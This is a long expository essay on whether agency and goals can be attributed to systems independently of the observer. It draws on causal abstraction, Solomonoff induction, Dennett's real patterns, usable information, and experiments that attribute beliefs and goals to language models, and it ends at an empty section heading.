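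In reply to a question about computing costs, Kenton wrote that he expected the presence of agency to survive a change to coarser variables, though not the number of agents or the labels, but that he had no results on this. The expectation can't hold without restrictions, because merging all the variables into one would leave no arrows to find. The paper is more cautious, stating that coarse-graining may affect whether agents are discovered. *Discovering Agents (Abstract Reprint)* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) reprints the abstract of the 2023 journal version, which limits the claim to a given set of variables and certain assumptions.

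### Sorting a physical system into variables

When Zachary Kenton (2022) announced *Discovering Agents* on an online forum, Ryan Carey objected that the definition works well only if someone has already sorted the variables into ordinary ones and mechanisms. To apply it to a physical system, one has to know what counts as a policy and what inside the system represents its influence on the world. The representation matters because an action's effects come too late to influence the policy behind it. Carey asked whether a spinal reflex is a policy, and whether an ant's decision to fight comes from a representation of a desire to save its queen. He doubted that such questions have objectively right answers.

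Tom Everitt, who co-wrote the paper, agreed that the method relies on this division but replied that repeated trials provide a natural one. In the paper's example, a program repeatedly chooses between options and receives a reward. Its rule for choosing in the second round depends on what it chose and earned in the first. If a modeller leaves out the events of the first round but keeps their influence, the graph has an arrow directly from the reward's mechanism to the second-round rule. Merging the two rounds then gives a graph in which the choice is a decision and the reward is a utility.

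This is a good answer for systems that learn between rounds, but someone still has to decide what a round is. The method also assumes that the rule stays fixed within a round, and Leventov objected that people can change their policy in response to a single event.

Everitt replied that the reflex would be different if humans had evolved in a different world, so it reflects a decision by evolution, much as a thermostat reflects its designers' decisions. He also hoped to define "proper agents", which adapt by themselves rather than inheriting their agency. A human would qualify, and the ant probably wouldn't. Such a definition would settle whether to count the designers, but he described his thoughts on it as half-developed.

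### When several agents can count as one

Kenton and colleagues also apply their algorithm to an actor-critic program, a common design in reinforcement learning. The critic predicts the reward for each possible action, and the actor takes the action with the highest prediction. That action affects the state of the world, which determines the real reward. The algorithm finds two agents. The actor's utility is the critic's prediction for the chosen action, and the critic's utility is the accuracy of that prediction.

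Neither the actor nor the critic has the reward as its utility, though the program as a whole seems to pursue it. A graph that leaves out the critic shows a single agent that maximises reward. Kenton and colleagues say this graph is also accurate, but they don't prove it.

Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, supply the proof. They use causal abstraction, a set of conditions under which a coarse causal model is faithful to a finer one. It requires two translations. One, τ, turns values of the fine variables into values of the coarse ones. The other, ω, turns interventions on the fine mechanisms into interventions on the coarse ones. The coarse model is faithful if, for every intervention i that ω can translate,

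distribution of τ(fine outcomes) after i = distribution of coarse outcomes after ω(i)

Intervening on the fine model and then summarising the result must give the same answer as intervening on the summary. A "strong" abstraction also requires that every setting of each coarse mechanism correspond to some fine intervention.

Suppose an actor-critic program can reach a good state, which pays a reward with probability 0.9, or a bad state, which pays it with probability 0.1. Action 1 leads to the good state with probability 0.2, and action 2 does so with probability 0.7. An accurate critic predicts

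Action 1: 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26

Action 2: 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66

The actor takes action 2, as a single reward-maximising agent would. If someone changes the world so that action 1 leads to the good state nine times in ten, the prediction rises to 0.82 and the actor switches to action 1, as the single agent would. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that the two models agree for all such probabilities, and that the one-agent model is a strong abstraction of the other.

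The agreement covers only the interventions that the coarse model can represent. If someone tampered with the critic so that it overrated action 1, the actor would take action 1 even when that earned less. The one-agent model has no critic, so it can't represent this change.

Two agents with a shared goal don't always form a single agent. In another example, two players each choose 0 or 1. Each gets 1 point if they both choose 0, 2 points if they both choose 1, and nothing otherwise. If each player responds as well as possible to the other's choice, they can get stuck choosing 0, because neither gains by changing alone. A single agent controlling both choices would always choose 1 for both, so the one-agent model is unfaithful. It becomes faithful if each player instead chooses assuming that the other will adapt. Whether the pair forms one agent thus depends on how the players reason, not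 on the observer.

### Countries as voters' agents

Jørgensen and colleagues also measured how well one can treat a country as an agent. They simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in all, each country voting on its own level of pollution. In the coarse model, country c chooses its pollution q to maximise

A q − B q² − D Q²

where Q is the world's total pollution and A, B and D represent the country's preferences. Each citizen has preferences of the same form. The experimenters lowered citizens' taste for pollution by varying amounts, as a tax or a campaign might. They trained a neural network on 1,000 such interventions to translate changes in the citizens' preferences into changes in the countries', and tested it on 500 others.

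The table gives the average error in predicted pollution, summed over the five countries. The baseline always predicts the level before any intervention.

| Voting method | Countries as agents | Baseline | Change in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens report their preferences, with payments that make honesty worthwhile | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% lower |
| The median vote wins | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% lower |
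| A randomly chosen citizen decides | 5.077 | 4.645 | 9.3% higher |

For the method with payments, the coarse model is exactly faithful in theory, because the sum of the citizens' utilities has the same form as the country's utility. The remaining error of 0.062 must therefore come from the learned translation. The median vote has no such proof, so its low error is more informative.

The result for the random dictator depends on which variables the model includes. Once the dictators are known, each country pollutes exactly as its dictator prefers, given what the others do, and the dictator's utility has the required form. A model that included the dictators' identities could therefore represent every country as a perfect agent. The model that Jørgensen and colleagues tested omits them and predicts worse than the baseline. Even if the first model captures the dictator's agency and not the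 country's, outsiders who deal with the country see the same behavior.

### What causal abstraction converts

Causal abstraction gives a rule for converting fine models into coarse ones. Someone who has the two-agent model of the actor-critic program and both translations can work out what the one-agent model predicts, and so why another observer sees a single agent pursuing reward. The two-agent model can't be recovered from the one-agent model, because a program that calculated the expected reward directly, with no critic, could have the same one-agent model. To convert between two different coarse models, observers would generally need a finer model that both represent faithfully.

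Moving between levels preserves a causal model's predictions, but not necessarily its attributions of agency. One faithful model has two agents and the other, equally faithful, has one, and the agents' goals also differ.

One theorem provides something close to an invariant. If the mechanisms behind a variable respond to nothing, as with a finished thermostat's switching rule, then no strong abstraction that keeps the variable's inputs distinct can turn it into a non-trivial agent. Observers who choose different coarse models within these limits must therefore reach the same verdict. The inputs must stay distinct because someone who lumped cold and warm readings together would see the heater come on more often in a cold month and might conclude that the rule had adapted to the weather.

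However, "non-trivial" is a weak requirement. Jørgensen and colleagues require that the variable respond to something and that its behaviour be optimal for some utility function, even one that gives every outcome the same score. A metal strip that weakened whenever the heater ran hotter would count as a non-trivial agent. The terminal arrows of Kenton and colleagues exclude the strip, because it would keep weakening even if the switch had no effect on the room.

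The conditions for a faithful model narrow the choice of variables by excluding groupings that give wrong predictions, such as the one-agent model of the two players who can get stuck at 0. But like Markov blankets, they leave many candidates. Every model is faithful to itself, and an observer can make the ordinary version of the test easier to pass by letting ω translate fewer interventions. Jørgensen and colleagues in general require only that ω match the grouping of variables, and they believe any further restriction has to come from the context. An engineer who may have to repair the critic needs the two-agent model, while someone who only wants to predict which action the program will take in a new environment can use the one-agent model.

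## Whether a universal measure of simplicity can replace the choice of frame

Several causal models can be faithful to the same program, and several goals can fit the same thermostat's behavior. When explanations fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Abel and colleagues count this preference as part of the observer's frame, so a measure of simplicity that every observer had to accept would answer their argument.

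### Weighting every description by its length

Ray Solomonoff proposed a measure of this kind in 1964. An observer writes every description as a program for one universal computer, the reference machine, and counts the program's bits. A universal computer is one that can run any program that any other computer can run. The description length of a string x, also known as its Kolmogorov complexity, is

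K_U(x) = length of the shortest program that makes machine U print x

A short program, such as "print 'on' a million times", can produce the record of a heater that stayed on for a million steps. For a record of a million coin tosses, there is almost certainly no program much shorter than the record itself.

Solomonoff's prior gives a description of length ℓ a weight of 2^(−ℓ). A ten-bit description has a weight of 1/1,024, and each further bit halves it. The observer then averages over all computable descriptions d:

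M(record) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(d)) × (probability that d gave to the record)

A sum of positive terms is at least as large as any one of them. *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026) states the resulting bound, which in terms of log loss in bits is

loss of M ≤ loss of d + ℓ(d)

If a 100-bit program predicts a thermostat perfectly, the average loses at most 100 bits in total, even over a million steps. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, gives a second guarantee for such averages. If one of the rules in the average generates the data, the average's predictions converge to that rule's with probability 1.

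Two observers may use different reference machines, much as two programmers may use different languages. But each machine can run the other's programs with the help of an interpreter, a fixed program that translates them. This leads to the invariance theorem, which *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) states for any two universal machines U and V. There is a constant c such that, for every x,

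K_V(x) − c ≤ K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c

The constant c can be the length of the longer interpreter, which depends on the machines but not on x. If both interpreters fit into 300 bits, the observers' total losses never differ by more than 300 bits, which over a million steps is at most 0.0003 bits per step on average. So observers could start with any machine, and enough shared evidence would bring their predictions together. No other proposal comes as close to a standard that people with different starting points would have to accept.

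But nobody can calculate M exactly. Sterkenburg explains why with an argument from the philosopher Hilary Putnam. If a computer program could learn to predict every computable sequence, someone could build a computable sequence by running the program at each step and choosing an outcome to which it gave a probability of 1/2 or less. The program would then lose at least one bit on every step. People can therefore only approximate M, and two observers who agreed on the machine might still approximate it differently.

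### Ten bits between an agent and a device

Two observers can agree on what a thermostat will do next and still disagree about whether it is an agent. Orseau and colleagues compare the total losses of two kinds of description. A constant term in the loss becomes negligible when averaged over many steps, but it remains in the totals they compare.

On the triangle's direct path to the magenta balloon, the goal-based description won by 6.85 nats:

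6.85 / ln 2 ≈ 9.9 bits

If a machine needed ten more bits to describe every goal but no more to describe mechanisms, each goal's weight would fall by a factor of 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Odds of about 940 to 1 for an agent would then become odds of about 1.1 to 1 for a device. This calculation is not from Orseau and colleagues, who gave their four goals equal weights in that experiment. Ten bits is very little; a programming language that required a two-letter keyword before every goal would add more.

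One might hope that a longer record would settle the matter. Against the simple reactive devices of the experiment, it could, because the margin would keep growing for as long as the triangle went straight to its goals. But Solomonoff's prior admits every computable device, and Orseau and colleagues point out that these devices include an interpreter for agents. It is a program that takes a goal, works out the best action and performs it. If the interpreter is c bits long, then

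device loss ≤ agent loss + c

The goal-based description can therefore never win by more than c bits, however long anyone watches.

A similar limit applies in the other direction if observers may attribute any computable goal. The goal of doing whatever a deterministic mechanism does takes only slightly more bits to describe than the mechanism itself, so

agent loss ≤ device loss + c′

provided that the class of agents gives some weight to agents that never make mistakes. The margin then stays between −c′ and c forever.

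Those limits depend on the machine. If planning is a built-in instruction, c might be a few bits, and nobody could ever have strong evidence that a deterministic system was an agent. If planning takes a 5,000-bit program, the odds for an agent could reach 2^5,000 to 1 on the same behaviour. The agent description has this advantage only because it doesn't have to include the planner. If it did, the two descriptions would be the same program.

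### Charging for running time

Orseau and colleagues suggest replacing Solomonoff's prior for devices with Jürgen Schmidhuber's speed prior, which also gives less weight to programs that take a long time to run. This greatly weakens the invariance theorem, because a device that contains an interpreter has to do all its planning itself. Leonid Levin's related measure gives an idea of the size of the penalty. It adds the base-2 logarithm of the running time to the program's length, so running a million times as long adds about 20 bits.

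The speed prior creates the opposite bias. It penalises a device for the time it spends calculating, but doesn't penalise an agent for the time it takes to find the best actions. Orseau and colleagues warn that if every device can also be described as an agent, everything may look like an agent. To compensate, they suggest penalising goals more heavily, for example with a weight of 2^(−2ℓ) instead of 2^(−ℓ).

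A 20-bit goal then receives a penalty of 40 bits. With a factor of 1.5 instead of two, the penalty would be 30 bits, and that ten-bit difference is again enough to reverse a verdict as close as the one on the magenta balloon. Orseau and colleagues give no reason for choosing two over 1.5.

### The search for a natural machine

None of this would matter much if one reference machine were clearly right. In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, Müller (2010) tries to find a way to tell natural machines from contrived ones. He takes an ordinary universal machine and a string s of a million random bits, then defines a second machine that prints s when its input is 0. If the input starts with 1, the second machine drops the 1 and runs the ordinary machine on the rest.

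The contrived machine is also universal, but it produces s from random input with probability at least 1/2, while the ordinary machine does so with probability about 2^(−1,000,000). A stricter definition of universality doesn't exclude the contrived machine. *All Kolmogorov complexity functions are optimal, but are some more optimal?* (2025) discusses Solomonoff's requirement that, for any other machine, some fixed prefix makes the universal machine behave like it. The contrived machine meets this requirement because the prefix 1 turns it into the ordinary one.

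Müller noticed that imitation is much easier in one direction. The contrived machine needs one extra bit to imitate the ordinary machine, which needs about a million bits to imitate the contrived one. He therefore imagined a random walk that always stays among universal machines. At each step, the current machine reads one random bit and then behaves like some machine, possibly a different one, and the walk moves to that machine. If the walk visited machines with stable long-run frequencies, it would rarely visit contrived ones, and the frequencies would rank all machines without anyone choosing a reference machine.

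He proved that no such frequencies exist. The walk can move along an endless series of machines and never return. A second, more revealing proof relabels every machine's outputs by the same computable rule, for instance by swapping all zeros and ones. The machines still imitate one another exactly as before, so a string and its relabelled version must have the same probability. Repeated relabelling can turn any string into infinitely many others, all equally probable, so each would need to have probability zero. Some smaller sets of machines do have stable frequencies, but relabelling such a set gives a different one that could just as reasonably be called natural.

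Müller concludes that every attempt to remove the constants must fail, because there are always several ways to encode things as strings. His theorems prove less than this. They rule out his random walk over all universal machines, and they show that facts about which machines imitate which cannot single out one set of machines as natural. People could still choose a machine for some other reason. But encoding is a real problem for attributing agency, because one observer's code may give its shortest string to "keep the room warm", and another's to "keep the room warm until Friday and cold after that".

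### When simplicity guides action

In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) show that the choice of machine matters even more when a system uses simplicity to decide what to do. They study AIXI, an idealised agent that maximises expected reward averaged over all computable environments, with more weight on simpler ones. They prove that AIXI can't have an invariance theorem like the one for prediction.

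Their main construction starts with any computable policy. In a specially built environment, everything looks normal as long as the agent follows the policy, but after a single departure the reward is zero forever. They then choose a universal prior that puts nearly all its weight on this environment and a share of ε/(1 + ε) on the ordinary average. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and ε is 0.01, the most that a departure can be expected to earn is

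0.01 / 1.01 ≈ 0.0099

AIXI therefore sticks to the policy whenever the policy's expected reward is above 0.01. Experience doesn't correct the prior, because the two environments give the same observations until AIXI departs from the policy, which it never does.

McGregor and colleagues used a similar environment to show that any deterministic policy can be the only optimal one. An observer cannot always dismiss belief in such an environment as too complicated, because a universal simplicity prior based on one of Leike and Hutter's machines gives that belief most of the weight. Under such a prior, a thermostat stuck at "off" could be behaving optimally.

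The same problem affects a measure of intelligence that Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed in 2007, which averages a policy's rewards over all computable environments. For any computable policy, including one that does nothing, there is a machine on which it scores almost as high as possible. In *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, Leike (2016) calls such measures "entirely subjective". He also proves that Thompson sampling, a learning method, eventually does as well as the best policy. But this guarantee concerns a learner's performance, and an observer can't use it to determine which systems are agents.

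These results leave open the possibility of a natural machine. Leike and Hutter regard their machines as examples of what a definition of "natural" should exclude. One candidate test requires that a proposed machine and a reference machine each have a short interpreter for the other. Leike and Hutter object that this test only moves the choice to the reference machine.

The test may also be too weak. The machine built around a fixed policy needs about log₂(1/ε) extra bits to run the reference machine's programs, which is 7 when ε is 0.01. In the other direction, the number of extra bits is roughly the length of the reference machine's description of itself plus the lengths of the policy and ε. "Always off" is a very short policy, so a machine built around it could pass unless the limit were strict. The test works better against another of their machines, which makes all policies equally good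 over a lifetime of m steps. That machine needs m extra bits to imitate the reference machine, or a million for a lifetime of a million steps.

### Splitting behaviour into goals and planning

Even with an uncontroversial machine, the simplest account of a system may get its goal wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider an observer who knows a person's whole policy and wants to work out the person's goals. People make systematic mistakes, so the observer has to infer two things at once, a reward function R and a planner p that turns rewards into behaviour:

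p(R) = policy

Here are five such pairs for the thermostat in the familiar room. They all produce its ordinary switching rule.

| Planner | Goal |
|---|---|
| Finds the best policy | A warm room, with a cost of 1/2 for each step of heating |
| Follows the switching rule whatever its goal is | None, since everything scores zero |
| Takes the action that scores most right now | 1 for following the switching rule, 0 for anything else |
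| Takes the action that scores least right now | −1 for following the switching rule, 0 for anything else |
| Finds the worst policy | A cold room, with a bonus of 1/2 for each step of heating |

Armstrong and Mindermann call the middle three degenerate and prove that they are always among the simplest:

1. Take the simplest pair that fits the behaviour. Running its planner on its goal produces the policy, so describing the policy takes at most a few more bits than describing the pair.
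2. Each degenerate pair can be built from the policy with a few more bits.
3. Each degenerate pair is therefore within a few bits of the simplest pair.

They also prove that reversing both the planner and the goal, as in the last row, adds only a few bits. Simplicity therefore can't distinguish a person who wants something and pursues it fairly well from one who wants the opposite and pursues it badly.

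The proofs assume a "reasonable" language, one in which operations such as reversing a goal have short programs. The result would be false in a language that used the single symbol 0 for the sensible pair and very long strings for all the others. Someone would have to know the sensible pair already to design that language.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without proving it, that the sensible pair is considerably more complex than the degenerate ones. Their evidence is that human biases take a lot of detail to specify and that people, including those from different cultures, disagree about what is rational. This evidence is convincing for humans, but a thermostat has no such biases, so its sensible pair might be nearly as short as the degenerate ones. Even then, simplicity would give little reason to prefer the sensible pair.

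A degenerate pair can also have a goal built into its planner. Suppose the shortest program for a chess player's moves works by searching for positions that lead to a win. A planner that ignores the goal it is paired with could run exactly that program. So the theorem shows that description length doesn't determine where the planner ends and the goal begins, but it leaves open whether anything in the player corresponds to wanting to win.

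Looking inside the system might help to identify its goal. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice calls Bob's bet at poker. She may want his money and think her hand is better, or she may want to flatter him by losing and think his hand is better. These two possibilities correspond to different programs, one that estimates her chances from the cards and another that estimates them from Bob's manner, so someone who could read Alice's program could tell which goal she had. But that person would have to know that a variable labelled as her chance of winning represented it.

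Several simpler repairs fail. Counting running time doesn't exclude the planner that ignores its goal, because it runs as fast as the policy itself. Requiring the planner and the goal to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but a combination of two of them, each used in a different set of situations, could still meet the requirement. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people who agree about one another's goals must share "normative assumptions" that go beyond simplicity. Orseau and colleagues make an assumption of this kind when they fix the planner in advance as one that usually takes the best action. This rules out planners that ignore or oppose their goals, but not the goal of following the switching rule for its own sake.

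### Agreeing on a machine

An observer who averages over all universal machines still has to choose how to weight them. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) shows that these averages yield the same class of priors as single machines do, so some single machine would have given the observer the same prior.

A stricter approach is to accept only what holds on every universal machine. *Realism about the external world* (2026) defends this for a theory of prediction. For example, after a long enough run of ones, Solomonoff's method makes another one almost certain whichever machine it uses. Very few attributions of agency would meet this standard. Any finite difference in length between describing a system as an agent and describing it as a device disappears on a machine that makes the shorter kind of description long enough. A longer record of the system's behavior doesn't help if the difference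 stays below a fixed limit as the record grows.

*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) proposes that people settle on a "Schelling point" machine, one that everyone chooses because it stands out. Each person could still use a favourite language through an interpreter, which would count as part of their background information. If the shared machine were simple enough, the paper argues, the remaining constants would be small and the exact choice would matter little. This is plausible for learning from large amounts of data, but less so when ten bits decide whether a system counts as an agent. Observers with different background information could also still disagree. The agreement on a machine would be a convention, like measuring a train's speed relative to the track.

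*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) uses the environment as the reference machine, in a model where the environment can run any algorithm. The idea is attractive because observers share a world that none of them chose. In the model, the definition of the environment determines what a program is and how long it is. But for a real thermostat in a real house, someone would have to choose an encoding by deciding which physical arrangements count as programs and how many bits each one contains.

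## Whether usefulness depends on the observer

People who can't agree on which description of a thermostat is simplest might still agree on which is most useful. Abel and colleagues do not formalise or compare rules that select frames by predictive or explanatory power, leaving that to later work. Predictive and explanatory power are different, since a falling barometer predicts a storm without explaining it. An observer therefore has to decide what a frame should be useful for.

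### How many errors a short description is worth

In *Real Patterns* (1991), Dennett connected usefulness with compression. He argued that data contain a real pattern if some description of them is shorter than the full record, whether or not anyone has found that description. The description may contain mistakes, because it can still be shorter than the full record after a list of corrections is added.

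Take a record of whether a heater was on or off in each of 1,000 hours. Written out in full, it has 1,000 bits. Here are two imaginary descriptions of it:

| | "On in the evenings" | A detailed schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the description | 20 bits | 200 bits |
| Hours with an error | 100 | 10 |
| Length of the corrections | 464 bits | 78 bits |
| Total | 484 bits | 278 bits |

The length of the corrections in bits is the base-2 logarithm of the number of ways to choose which hours are wrong. For 100 wrong hours out of 1,000, that is log₂ C(1000, 100) ≈ 464 bits. Both totals are well below 1,000 bits, so both patterns are real.

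An observer who needs the exact record should use the schedule, but one who can tolerate mistakes may prefer the shorter rule. If an error is as bad as λ extra bits, the two descriptions cost the same when

20 + 100λ = 200 + 10λ, which gives λ = 2

The evening rule is better below 2 bits per error, and the schedule is better above that. Dennett accepted this consequence. In his example, two people bet on different patterns they see in the same data, and both can make money. He thought no deeper fact settles which of them is right. The lengths also depend on the reference machine, but people who used the same machine could still disagree about λ.

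### The predictor that needs no agents

Someone with unlimited computing power could predict behavior without attributing beliefs and desires. Dennett considered this objection in *True Believers*, where he imagined Martians who predict everything people do by calculating the motions of their particles. The Martians would not need to attribute beliefs and desires to people, just as we do not need to attribute them to a lectern. If something is an agent because it is useful to describe it as one, people seem to be agents for one another but not for the Martians.

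Dennett replied that the Martians would miss a real pattern. If they watched a stockbroker order 500 shares, they could predict every movement of his fingers and vocal cords, but they would not see what those movements have in common with the countless others that would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market. Dennett added that the Martians could not avoid taking the intentional stance towards themselves and one another.

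He also described a prediction contest between the Martian and a human. They hear a woman answer the phone, and her side of the conversation reveals that her husband is bringing his boss home for dinner and will buy wine on the way. The human predicts that a car will soon arrive with two people and a bottle in it. The Martian reaches the same prediction only after an enormous calculation, and does not understand how the human made it so quickly.

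The stockbroker example is good evidence that the pattern exists regardless of who observes it. It doesn't show that the Martians would predict anything more accurately by noticing the pattern, since they could simulate each alternative set of movements. The contest shows that the human's method takes much less computation, which matters only to an observer with limited computing power. Dennett's reply therefore makes the pattern independent of the observer, but not its usefulness for prediction.

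### Four measures of usefulness

The replies to the Martians appeal to different kinds of usefulness. At least four are worth separating:

| Measure | A frame does well if | What the observer has to fix |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive accuracy | Its forecasts have a low log loss | The outcomes to forecast |
| Computing cost | Its forecasts take few steps to work out | The computer and the accuracy needed |
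| Counterfactual explanation | It gives correct answers about what would have happened otherwise | The alternatives that count |
| Control | It helps someone bring about a chosen change | The change and the available interventions |

Maximum entropy goal-directedness and Orseau and colleagues' comparison of agents with devices both measure predictive accuracy. The length of a description is different from the amount of computation needed to use it. "It always plays the best move" describes a perfect chess player in a few words, but no existing computer could work out all of that player's moves.

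Counterfactual explanation comes from the philosopher James Woodward, who argued in *Making Things Happen* (2003) that explanations show what would have been different under other conditions. The thermostat's goal of reaching 20° explains why the heater came on if we can also use it to work out that the heater would have stayed off with the dial set to 15°.

*Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* (2022), by the biologist Michael Levin, proposes judging a system's agency by which methods control its behaviour most efficiently. Changing a mechanical clock's behaviour takes tools, but one can change a thermostat's by resetting its target, a dog's by training it and a person's by giving reasons. On this view, an observer should attribute whatever level of agency gives the best way to influence the system. However, people can sometimes explain behaviour they cannot control. For example, the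 Moon's position explains the tides, but nobody can move the Moon.

A small example shows how prediction and control can rank two frames differently. Suppose a thermostat has a dial and a small light that usually comes on just before the heater does. The heater is on half the time. The light frame describes the thermostat as a device and includes only the light and the heater. The goal frame includes the dial, the room's temperature and the heater, and attributes the goal of bringing the room to the dial's setting. Suppose forecasts from the light are right 99% of the time and forecasts from the goal 90% of the time, whether the heater is about to be on or off. The log losses per step are then

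Light frame: −0.99 log₂ 0.99 − 0.01 log₂ 0.01 ≈ 0.08 bits

Goal frame: −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits

Now suppose the observer wants to turn the heater on without touching it. In the light frame, the observer can change only the light. Switching it on by hand has no effect on the heater, which is still on only 50% of the time. In the goal frame, the observer can turn the dial above the room's temperature, which we can suppose works 90% of the time. The goal frame is therefore better for control, although the light frame is better for prediction.

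A larger frame with both the light and the dial would do well on both measures, and it could describe the dial purely mechanically, as something that moves a contact. Frames are therefore more useful for control when they contain causes the observer can reach, and including goals helps only when thinking about goals is the easiest way to find those causes.

### Information for a limited observer

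Information theory has its own version of the Martian objection. Let X be a complete physical record and Y what the system does next. For any function t,

I(t(X); Y) ≤ I(X; Y)

A goal inferred from the record is a function of the record, so by the data processing inequality it can't improve the predictions of an observer who already makes full use of the record.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define information in a way that takes the observer's limits into account. They start with a set 𝒱 of models that the observer is able to use. Each model turns X into a forecast of Y, and the observer must also have the option of ignoring X. Then

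H_𝒱(Y | X) = lowest average log loss for any model in 𝒱, given X

H_𝒱(Y) = the same, without X

I_𝒱(X → Y) = H_𝒱(Y) − H_𝒱(Y | X)

If 𝒱 contains every possible model, this is ordinary mutual information. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) describes it as an "observer-relative generalization of Shannon information".

Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message, which contains as much Shannon information as the plain text because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt it. A reader who can't break the code learns almost nothing from the message until someone else decrypts it. So computation can create usable information, although the data processing inequality rules this out for Shannon information.

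The same thing can happen with a thermostat. Suppose it has two sensors, each independently equally likely to read "cold" or "warm", and it runs the heater only when they disagree. Suppose a forecast based on the clock is right 75% of the time, whether the heater is on or off. The flexible observer can use any rule, while the limited observer can only add up the evidence from each sensor separately. The table gives the usable information about the heater.

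| Input | Flexible observer | Limited observer |
|---|---|---|
| Both sensor readings | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| The clock | 0.19 bits | 0.19 bits |
| Whether the readings differ | 1 bit | 1 bit |

Neither sensor reading alone gives any information about the heater, so adding up their separate evidence leaves the chances at 50–50. The flexible observer should rely on the sensors and the limited observer on the clock, even though both have the same data and use log loss. If the limited observer is told whether the readings differ, it can use that information as well as the flexible observer can.

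Knowing an agent's goals can help a limited observer, but only if the observer can work out what follows from them. For example, knowing that a driver wants to reach the airport is of little use to someone who has no map. An observer who can't plan a route would do better with a list of the driver's usual turns.

### Whether such a score is universal

Xu and colleagues prove that one can estimate usable information from a sample if the models in 𝒱 are not too complex. The error typically shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so four times as much data halves it. Two laboratories that agree on 𝒱, the inputs, the outcomes and the population will therefore converge on the same answer as their samples grow, even if they disagree about agency.

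Such a score is objective in the same way as the fact that grass is food for cows. People can accept that fact without a reason to eat grass. Similarly, everyone should accept that the clock is more useful than the sensors to the limited observer, but the flexible observer has no reason to switch to the clock.

The ranking changes from one observer to another. The flexible observer can work out the limited observer's ranking by considering only the models that add up evidence, but the limited observer may be unable to do the reverse, because that would require running models outside 𝒱. Observers who share the same limits and task can use the score to settle disputes about which frame to choose. The score can be called a universal procedure for comparing frames, but not a universal standard of agency, because observers who follow it correctly can reach different verdicts.

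A more ambitious defence would consider only observers that could exist. Probably nobody could ever measure every particle in a person and calculate the person's behaviour before it happened. If so, Dennett's Martians are impossible, and every real observer has a reason to use beliefs and desires to predict where a person will be next Tuesday. This restriction is better justified than most, because it comes from physics rather than from opinions about agency. It doesn't help much with the thermostat, whose mechanism is easy to follow. Observers would also still have different tasks, and a surgeon repairing an artery has little use for the patient's ambitions.

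Removing the task altogether would be even harder. In *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior*, Samengo (2017) treats behaviour as goal-directed when many different starting points lead to the same end, as when a football from anywhere on the pitch ends up in the goal. She argues that observing such behaviour is itself goal-directed. If this is right, the observer's own goals are part of how agents get noticed.

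### Predicting language models from their beliefs

Researchers have begun to test whether attributing beliefs to language models helps predict what the models will do. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a party game with hidden roles, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. For each case, they asked 16 questions about the same unknown fact: three about how likely it was and 13 about decisions that depended on it, such as whether to screen the patient.

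Smolin and Wilder represented a model's belief in each case by a single number z between 0 and 1. For each yes-or-no decision, they fitted two numbers, a and b, with b above zero:

log-odds of "yes" = a + b × log-odds of z

A stronger belief must therefore make "yes" more likely. They fitted the equations on some cases and tested them on others. In one test, they inferred z from the three likelihood answers and predicted the 13 decisions, and in another they did the reverse.

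They measured success partly by concordance, the share of pairs of cases that the predictions put in the right order. Guessing would score 0.5. The most capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95, and weaker ones scored much lower. For the best models, the numerical probability alone gave over 90% of the predictive performance. Representing the belief with two numbers, or allowing more flexible curves, made almost no difference.

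Smolin and Wilder also presented the same decision in two ways. A bet that wins two points if the patient is ill and loses one otherwise is worth taking when the probability of illness is above 1/3, so an instruction to screen patients above that probability should give the same answers. Weaker models often needed more confidence to accept the bet than to follow the instruction, while the strongest showed little difference. An observer who assumed that every model was trying to maximise points would predict the weaker ones badly, even after attributing the right beliefs to them.

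These results are impressive, but they don't determine which frame to use. Smolin and Wilder decided in advance which fact the belief was about, and their prompts defined the decisions and often the payoffs. They compared the single belief only with more flexible versions of it. A statistical model that predicted the decisions directly from the patient's details, without any belief, might have done as well within one area. It would probably have generalised less well to new areas, where the predictions for the best models remained accurate.

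One of their experiments bears on where to draw the boundary. They had two models write five separate pieces of reasoning about a case, then asked for five probabilities after each piece. About half the variation in the answers to a case came from which piece of reasoning the model had written. Answers that followed the same reasoning generally predicted one another better than answers that followed different reasoning. So attributing a belief to the model together with the text it has written so far often predicts these answers better than attributing it to the model alone.

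### The goal and the ability fixed in advance

Everitt and colleagues study goals rather than beliefs, and they have to specify more in advance: the goal given in the prompt, a capability baseline measured on separate subtasks, and a zero point set by random performance. They tested each of eight models 30 times on every task with each number of blocks.

The choice of baseline can change the score a great deal. In the two-block tower task, each block is between 5 and 10 centimetres high, with every height equally likely. With three blocks to choose from, a random pair averages 15 centimetres and the tallest pair 16.25. Suppose a model's towers average 15.9 centimetres, and the simulations suggest that it could have averaged 16.2. Its goal-directedness is then

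(15.9 − 15) / (16.2 − 15) = 0.75

If the model had been equally careless when tested on single blocks, the simulations would also have given 15.9, and the model would have scored 1. Everitt and colleagues therefore assume that short subtasks require less goal-directedness than the full task. The model measured less during the full task, which supports this assumption.

They also acknowledge that training may have given the models other goals, such as finishing quickly. An observer who included speed in the goal might count a model that measured each block only once as fully pursuing it. The models ranked in roughly the same order across the four main tasks, which suggests that the scores reflect something stable about them, but a stable preference for finishing quickly could also explain this consistency.

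### Reading a goal and changing it

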